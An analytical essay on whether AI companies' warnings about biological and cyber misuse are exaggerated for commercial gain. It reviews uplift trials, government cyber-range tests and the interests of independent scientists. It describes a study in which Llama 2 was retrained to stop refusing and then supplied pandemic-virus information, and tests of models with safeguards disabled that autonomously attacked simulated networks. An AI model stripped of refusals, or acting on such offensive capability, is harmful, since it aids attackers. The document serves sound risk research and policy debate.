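To measure uplift, researchers usually compare two groups doing the same task, one with the internet and one with the internet plus an AI model. If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 14 out of 100 succeed with both, the model has multiplied the chance of success by 1.4.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied a similar comparison to open-weight models. They wanted researchers to measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The result depends heavily on which of these is the baseline. An open model might be far more useful to a criminal than a search engine and still add little to what a closed model with weak safeguards already provides. If the closed model's safeguards work, releasing the open one adds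 much more.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and colleagues' six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the marginal risk, asks how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found that past studies had mostly not measured marginal risk clearly. They also judged it to be low in some cases, such as the use of AI to find software flaws automatically, but later events have made that judgement look much less safe. Some of the Kapoor paper's 25 authors worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models, though about half were at universities.

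A two-group trial also can't show whether a model leads more people to attempt a weapon, because it recruits participants and tells them to try. As an invented example, suppose 50 people a year attempt to make a weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, which gives 0.005 expected successes a year. If a model raises each person's chance by 40 percent and encourages another 50 people to try, the figure rises to 0.014, nearly three times as high. A trial would detect only the 40 percent increase in each person's chance.

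### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Most early research on AI and bioterrorism tested whether a model would give out dangerous information, but not whether a search engine would have done as well. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) listed several such studies, including tests of OpenAI's own GPT-4, and acknowledged that only one, from the research institute RAND, had compared a model with existing sources. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity study had looked for steps missing from Google and textbooks, but Anthropic kept the details private.

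*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). Each of the dozen teams had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the exercise over seven weeks. DailyAI reported that the plans from teams with a model were marginally less viable than the others, and that no team produced a workable plan. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. However, the sample was small, and the outcome depended heavily on who was on each team. Mouton warned that later models might still help people plan such attacks.

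OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists who had it used a special version that did not refuse questions. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised scores by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model didn't save either group time. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and noted that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

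An AI company could want either result, since a frightening one might encourage regulation and a reassuring one helps sell the product. But OpenAI published a reassuring result three months after LeCun accused Altman of trying to control how the industry is regulated. That is hard to reconcile with a campaign to spread fear.

Both studies tested planning on paper. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argued that a lack of hands-on skill, materials and equipment would hinder most people who tried to use AI for biotechnology. Testing that argument would require a laboratory trial.

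### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The rest had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions from staff. The five tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not connect into a usable whole.

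The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial was also much too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the lower rates they saw, they calculated that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, an 80 percent chance would have required well over 600 participants, about four times as many as they had.

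Several other measures favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people in the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For someone with a 10 percent chance of finishing a task without AI, the best guess with AI is about 14 percent, but anything from 7 to 26 percent is consistent with the data. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but it probably excludes the dramatic gains that some warnings suggest, at least for those models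 and users.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues wrote that the funders had no authority over the trial. They registered their main measure before participants started and judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The result was not alarming, so it would not have helped developers who wanted to exaggerate the danger.

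### Bad advice in 2025, better advice in 2026

On written tests, the models look much stronger than the novices who used them. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions by expert virologists about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not whether anyone could carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues noted that leading models outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Their participants had access to those models but rated YouTube as more helpful than any single one.

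An expert's question already identifies what went wrong and which details matter. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Use of the models also varied widely, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, people who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

The models' mistakes were another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations, found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that the accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026. If bad advice explains part of the failure, the trial probably understates how much a newer model could help a beginner. But nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, and beginners can still make mistakes when following correct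 advice.

The trial only partly supports Ng's comparison with Olympic training, in which good advice doesn't spare anyone the hard work. The comparison fits the core sequence, which about 94 percent of participants failed, but it fits cell growing much less well, because more than half of the people without AI taught themselves a skill that the researchers had expected to be difficult. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to protect the public. Ng would point out that SecureBio, a non-profit devoted to biological risk, also has a reason to sound worried.

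The British government, not an AI company, published the International AI Safety Report 2026, by Yoshua Bengio and others. Hong and colleagues cite it for the concern that AI could spread dangerous laboratory skills, and also for the point that few studies test whether models with high benchmark scores improve people's work in a physical laboratory. These points are compatible, and the public evidence on novices doesn't go much further.

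None of these trials covers specialised models trained on genetic data, which may be a bigger concern than chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that attack bacteria. It described these models as relatively lightweight. A small specialised model could be trained with far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations at which American frontier laws begin to apply, so those laws might not cover it.

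### The British hacking tests

The main outside tester in cybersecurity is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It doesn't sell AI, but it depends on developers for early access to their models. It tests the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks.

One AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take human experts 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI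 therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

A month later a newer version of Mythos finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10, so the advance wasn't confined to the company that had issued the loudest warning. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracked the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Those rates multiply the length by about 2.8 and 5.9 a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The estimates rest on few long tasks, only six of which take eight hours or more, and AISI could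 not tell whether the jump was the start of a faster trend.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

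The result has important limits. AISI had the models' safeguards disabled, and the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching it. The testers turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

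AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. That gap matters less in hacking than it would in biology. Someone who gets virology advice from a chatbot still has to do skilled lab work, whereas a hacking model can carry out the attack itself. If a model can take over a network without human help, a customer with no skill could in principle launch an attack, provided the safeguards failed and the model had a way to reach the target.

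The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases are weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled test, because the attacks might have succeeded without AI.

### Was Mythos hype?

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos raised the familiar suspicion that the company was advertising its product. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* compiled the public evidence and treated finding a flaw in software separately from the attacker's next step, building an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of the flaw.

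Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploit building and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the benchmarks came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI has paid Epoch AI for a mathematics benchmark, so the index isn't wholly independent, but its results agree with AISI's tests.

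The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was mixed. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype, though its advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

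Defenders can use the same abilities. Several companies have used Mythos to find and fix flaws, roughly as Ng predicted in 2023 when he said such tools would favour defence. Whether they do depends on how quickly organisations install fixes, and many are slow.

### What the developers declare about their own models

The developers also publish thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards, and they report for themselves whether their models have reached them. In June 2025, OpenAI told Axios that it expected successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk tier for biology (Fortune, 2025). A month earlier, Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a similar level. Such a precaution does not show that the model gives anyone uplift. OpenAI defended acting early, saying it would be unacceptable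 to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards.

The cyber declaration for GPT-6 Astra is much stronger. OpenAI says the model meets its "Critical" threshold, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI reported a perfect score on one exploit benchmark but worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It says Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test.

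Test results from Irregular, a security laboratory that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, support the direction of that finding but show its limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

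| Evidence | Who ran it | Developers' money or help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-planning exercise, 2024 | RAND | None known | No measurable change in risk |
| Written biology trial, 2024 | OpenAI, with outside markers | OpenAI's own study | Small gains, not significant |
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | Hong and colleagues | Industry body among the funders; company staff advised | No significant gain; too small to settle the matter |
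| Cyber ranges, 2026 | AISI | Developers supplied the models | Fast rise; hardest range solved |
| Exploit index, 2026 | Epoch AI | Some benchmarks are the developers' own | Mythos about seven months ahead of trend |
| Hacking challenges, 2026 | Irregular | Worked with OpenAI | Large rise; no success on fully hardened targets |
| "Critical" cyber declaration, 2026 | OpenAI | Self-reported | Threshold met |

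Future biology tests may be harder to classify as government-funded or company-funded. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab will need firm rules on who chooses and publishes its tests, or it will be easy to criticize.

### Open models

Almost all the alarming cyber results come from closed models, so they are only indirect evidence of whether releasing weights is dangerous. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and in 2026 it found a narrower gap. The 2026 comparison covered advances only up to February, and AISI warned that it did not predict whether open models would match the later jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

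Kapoor and colleagues asked for evaluations that compare open models with existing tools and closed models, but most evaluations still don't do this systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Evidence from actual misuse is also inconclusive. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for weapons engineering. Most of these are closed products whose developers forbid such use. Closed access did not keep the militants out, but it gave developers a chance to notice them.

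### The accusation in 2023 and in 2026

In 2023 the critics had a good case that the public evidence on AI and bioweapons was thin. The first controlled studies, published in early 2024, found little or no uplift. Those results didn't show that the danger would stay small, and Amodei had forecast serious biological uplift for roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026. Hong and colleagues ran their trial at the start of that period and found that models were still giving beginners bad advice on harmless exercises, which counts against the early end of his forecast. By the later end, models were giving better written advice, but no laboratory trial covers that period, so the evidence is too limited to call the warnings either exaggerated or confirmed.

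The accusation has become harder to defend in cybersecurity. In November 2025, LeCun could still say that questionable company studies were stoking the fear. By the time Eisman called the danger "garbage" in September 2026, a government body with nothing to sell had published results from hacking tests of models from two rival companies, and Ng had accepted that the cyber risk was real.

Outside testers have confirmed the danger only in closed models made by the companies issuing the warnings, with the safeguards switched off. That is a good reason to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models closely. The case for also restricting open-weight models depends on a forecast that they will soon be as dangerous.

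## Do researchers with no commercial stake give the same warning?

The usual reply to the accusation is that people with no AI to sell are frightened too. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, made this reply in October 2023, just after Ng blamed big technology companies for the fear of extinction. Hinton wrote on X that he had left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this didn't fit the idea of a "big-tech conspiracy".

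Hinton's departure is good evidence that fear of AI doesn't come only from companies. It is weaker support for the companies' warnings about weapons, because much of what independent scientists fear is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people can't stop it. Only warnings about misuse directly address whether a terrorist could use a downloaded model to make a weapon.

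### Four scientists

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, has warned about both the misuse of AI and AI that turns against people on its own. When he left Google, he told the New York Times that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. He has since compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop, because criminals can retrain the models. In September 2026 he warned that AI could come to want to get rid of people even without a bad actor, NDTV Profit reported. He argues that a system given almost any goal will work out subgoals that help it get there, such as gaining more control.

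Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, also worries about both. He testified at the same Senate hearing as Amodei in July 2023 and recommended limiting who has access to powerful AI systems. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers biological and cyber misuse as well as loss of control.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. His main concern is loss of control. At the July 2023 hearing he asked for a rule requiring developers to recall systems that do certain prohibited things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. Open-weight developers cannot recall downloaded copies, so Russell, who does not sell AI models, was asking for a harsher rule than Anthropic was.

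In May 2024 the University of Oxford (2024) announced a paper that Russell had written with Hinton, Bengio and others. Russell said it called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The announcement mentions biological weapons only as something that AI systems might deploy by themselves in a war, which is very different from a chatbot helping a student make them.

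Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is the only one of the four who works on dangerous pathogens, and his warning is about misuse. In a 2023 study, he and his colleagues had volunteers pose as attackers and ask Llama 2 for help obtaining a pandemic virus. The normal version mostly refused. A version retrained to stop refusing gave some volunteers nearly all the information they needed. Esvelt's team concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to obtain such viruses, however good the original safeguards were.

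The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it provides little evidence about marginal risk. Still, a university laboratory reached almost exactly the conclusion that LeCun calls a pretext.

### The extinction statement

The best-known joint warning is the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't mention weapons, open models or regulation, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

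The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had more than 350 signatories at its launch, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), and the list on its page has since grown to about 690. The figures below come from a rough count of the affiliations people gave when they signed.

| Group | Share of signatories | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| University staff | Over half | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Esvelt among them |
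| Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI | About a fifth | Roughly 85 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, and a handful from the others |
| Everyone else | The rest | Philanthropists, former officials, executives of other companies, journalists, a musician |

Most of the signatories are academics, which counts against the claim that companies produced the statement. Not all of these academics know much about AI, since they include several astronomers and a professor of art. Few signatories specialise in pathogens, but Andy Weber, who once ran the US Defense Department's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, signed. A few of the professors also worked for a company, such as Samuel Bowman, who was at both New York University and Anthropic.

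Google's staff are by far the largest company group among the signatories. A few weeks later, Google told the US government that it opposed a central AI regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the statement was the start of a campaign for licences. Two Meta employees signed, but none of the company's leaders did, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. Meta had the most to lose from restrictions on open weights, so its leaders' absence may reflect commercial interest as much as Altman's signature does.

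### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Daniel Kokotajlo signed the statement while working on policy at OpenAI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk a stake worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

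After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and Altman said he was embarrassed that the clause existed. Kokotajlo therefore didn't lose the equity he had expected to give up. But he made his decision when he thought the money was gone, which is what matters for judging his sincerity. He later told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. His warning is mostly about loss of control.

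Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, though some headlines, including Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), credited him with three years at Anthropic. Anthropic shares begin to vest after six months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left before any of his equity vested.

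Coxon still owns OpenAI equity, though, and it might gain value if Ng is right that talk of apocalypse impresses investors. But he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and floated a temporary ban on making models more capable, neither of which would obviously raise its share price.

Coxon fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, a warning that has little to do with weapons in the hands of terrorists. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now and that the worst current models can do is "maybe hack into something", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was concerned about what a race would make it do later.

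Coxon's most useful evidence is about motive. He wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that "this is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives tone down their fears for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quoted Hubinger as adding that the risk from present models is low.

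Coxon's account suggests that the public warnings understate what insiders believe, which is hard to reconcile with Eisman's claim that the crisis is manufactured. It doesn't show that the insiders are right. People who fear AI are more likely to join Anthropic, and an employee who quit because he thought the danger was overblown would not get 115 million views.

### Who pays for the warnings?

A scientist can be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic and still depend on people with ties to those companies. Critics make this point most often about Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is probably the largest funder of research into catastrophic risks from AI, and its own main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

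In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round in 2021, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher who signed the extinction statement, also moved to Anthropic that year.

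In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network steered lawmakers away from present harms such as discrimination and towards remote catastrophes. They also worried that it favoured licences for advanced AI, which would help the leading companies. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship was not meant to pursue particular policies in Congress.

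Zwetsloot's answer is probably true of the instructions fellows received, but it doesn't address how they were chosen. Funders who worry about catastrophe will tend to support organisations that attract applicants with the same worry, and nobody has to tell those applicants what to write in a memo. But ordinary lobbyists also supply Congress with expertise, and most work for companies that want fewer rules.

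The funding is weaker evidence for a moat than it looks. Moskovitz made his fortune from Facebook, now Meta, the company with the most to lose from limits on open weights. He has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, so any gain should go to charity. The ties are better evidence that a small group of friends, colleagues and relatives came to share a view of AI, possibly a mistaken one, and then paid for much of the research that others cite to support it.

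Several of the researchers and groups presented as independent of one another have received money from the same funder, Open Philanthropy. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and more than $5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety. It also supported SecureBio and AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2025 it helped fund LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI, which started with about $30 million.

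The philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also donated to LawZero. Schmidt has invested in both Anthropic and LeCun's company, so he has funded most sides of this argument.

Ng's complaint that non-profits need frightening stories to raise funds therefore applies to some of these scientists, but it explains their opinions badly. Russell published a warning about advanced AI with the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2014, two years before the Berkeley grant. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, late in their careers and after winning the highest prize in their field, which meant arguing that their life's work might be dangerous. It is more plausible that the money went to people who already held these views than that it led them to those views.

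### Shares and side interests

Professors don't have to publish their shareholdings, so outsiders know only what has come out in company announcements and the press. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and competes with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has called debating extinction by a superintelligent AI an absurd use of time, so Hinton's warnings seem an unlikely way to promote his investment.

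The clearest conflict of interest involved Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a sister organisation of which co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2024 critics noticed that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing and might have won customers from the bill's audit requirement. He announced that July that he was giving up his stake. The moat theory tends not to cover this kind of potential gain, because a seller of audits profits from a rule whether or not the rule shuts anyone out of the market for models.

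| Person | Main warning | Known interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Misuse and loss of control | Invested in Cohere |
| Bengio | Misuse and loss of control | Runs a non-profit that depends on donors |
| Russell | Mostly loss of control | Open Philanthropy helped start his research centre |
| Esvelt | Misuse | Co-founded SecureBio, which has tested models for OpenAI |
| Kokotajlo | Mostly loss of control | Risked about $1.7 million in OpenAI equity |
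| Coxon | Loss of control | Gave up unvested Anthropic equity, kept his OpenAI equity |

Esvelt's link matters most for the weapons question, because SecureBio built the main virology test for AI models and helped reanalyse the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. So the independent case that chatbots could help make a biological weapon depends heavily on one organisation and its founder. SecureBio's tests may be sound, but the case would be stronger if more biologists outside that group had made it.

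### Academics who disagree

Many academics reject the warning altogether. When the extinction statement appeared, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Sheffield, said there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. He pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems already used in policing, courts and job interviews. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* made similar complaints and also cited exploited labour and AI's energy use.

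Sharkey and Ng agree that the danger is exaggerated, but they would disagree about what to do next. People who worry about biased policing software generally want more regulation of AI companies, including those that publish their model weights.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC in October 2026 that some of the companies' alarm could be marketing ahead of their stock market debuts, NDTV Profit reported. In the same week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called such warnings "made up". Hall has the better claim to independence, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

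The dissent most relevant to open weights comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that people will misuse AI but argue that trying to restrict powerful models to a few organisations is impractical and risky, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather strengthen later defences, such as computer security and public health. Their argument is better than most of the accusers' because it doesn't depend on the companies lying.

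### What the surveys found

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 percent or more. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. About two-thirds still thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones.

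Scientific American objected that such questions encourage alarming answers, and the wording did affect the answers, which lends the objection some support. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts also has ties to effective altruism. But even if the true median were 1 percent, it would be far above Ng's hypothetical 1 in 10 million.

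One survey question asked about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Nearly three-quarters of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more were worried about false information. AI researchers are not virologists, so their answers are better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of how hard it would be to make a virus.

People with less attachment to the field tend to be less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. The experts may understand the technology better, or they may have chosen the field partly because they thought it was very important.

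In 2025 the institute asked a more relevant question, how AI might change the risk of an epidemic caused by people. Its panel of biosecurity and biology experts gave a median annual chance of 0.3 percent for such an epidemic killing more than 100,000, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on SecureBio's test. Most expected this to take years, but when SecureBio ran the test, an OpenAI model had already reached that level. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk most of the way back to 0.3 percent.

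A fivefold increase is serious, but it is a forecast, and the laboratory trial that summer found that AI did not significantly help novices. These experts weren't selling AI, and their estimates fit Amodei's concern better than Eisman's dismissal of it as "garbage".

### LeCun's reply about ammunition

LeCun complained that Hinton, Bengio and Russell gave corporate lobbyists ammunition, which doesn't imply that anyone was paying them. In the same 2023 post, The Decoder reported, he called the three notable exceptions in an academic community that mostly supports open AI research. He may be right about that support, which the surveys above did not ask about. But the three are not exceptions in worrying about extinction, since many professors signed the extinction statement and many researchers gave extinction at least a 5 percent chance.

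The complaint about ammunition fits Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which the Baptists are useful to the bootleggers because they are sincere. A preacher paid by the bootleggers would help them much less. The theory therefore predicts that Hinton means what he says, and his sincerity would not show that Altman and Amodei aren't exploiting him.

LeCun's complaint has no bearing on whether Hinton is right. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, the possibility that OpenAI might benefit from the warning would be a poor reason for a scientist to keep quiet. Independent warnings are evidence on whether the danger is real, but the companies' motives have to be judged on other evidence.

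One piece of evidence is that the scientists and the companies often wanted different rules. In March 2023 Bengio and Russell signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have affected OpenAI first, since it had just released GPT-4. But Elon Musk also signed the letter and founded a rival company, xAI, that summer, so at least one signatory had an obvious interest in slowing OpenAI down.

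In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell urged California to pass SB 1047, which included liability for catastrophes, while OpenAI lobbied against it. Hinton and Bengio also backed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast, described the call as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The bill and the prohibition would both have constrained the leading developers directly, although a freeze that covered everyone would also have stopped their rivals from catching up.

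The Baptists in Yandle's story got the bars closed on Sundays, but the scientists got little of what they wanted, since SB 1047 was vetoed and the state laws that followed were much milder.

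## Does a commercial motive discredit a warning?

A commercial motive does not make a warning false. Judging a claim by its origin instead of its content is the genetic fallacy. Measles is dangerous even though vaccine makers profit when parents believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates the closely related circumstantial ad hominem with industrialists whose studies find that their factories pollute within the legal limit. People may dismiss such studies as self-serving even if the work is sound.

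Eisman came close to this mistake when he concluded from the developers' lack of moats that the danger is "garbage". The opposite mistake is to treat sincerity, such as Hinton's, as proof, since sincere people are often wrong.

Anyone can check an argument, whoever makes it, but motive matters when listeners have to take somebody's word. *Fallacies of relevance*, a textbook chapter on critical thinking, gives the example of a defence lawyer who brings up a witness's tax cheating. The lawyer commits no fallacy, because the jury can't see what the witness saw and has to decide whether to trust her.

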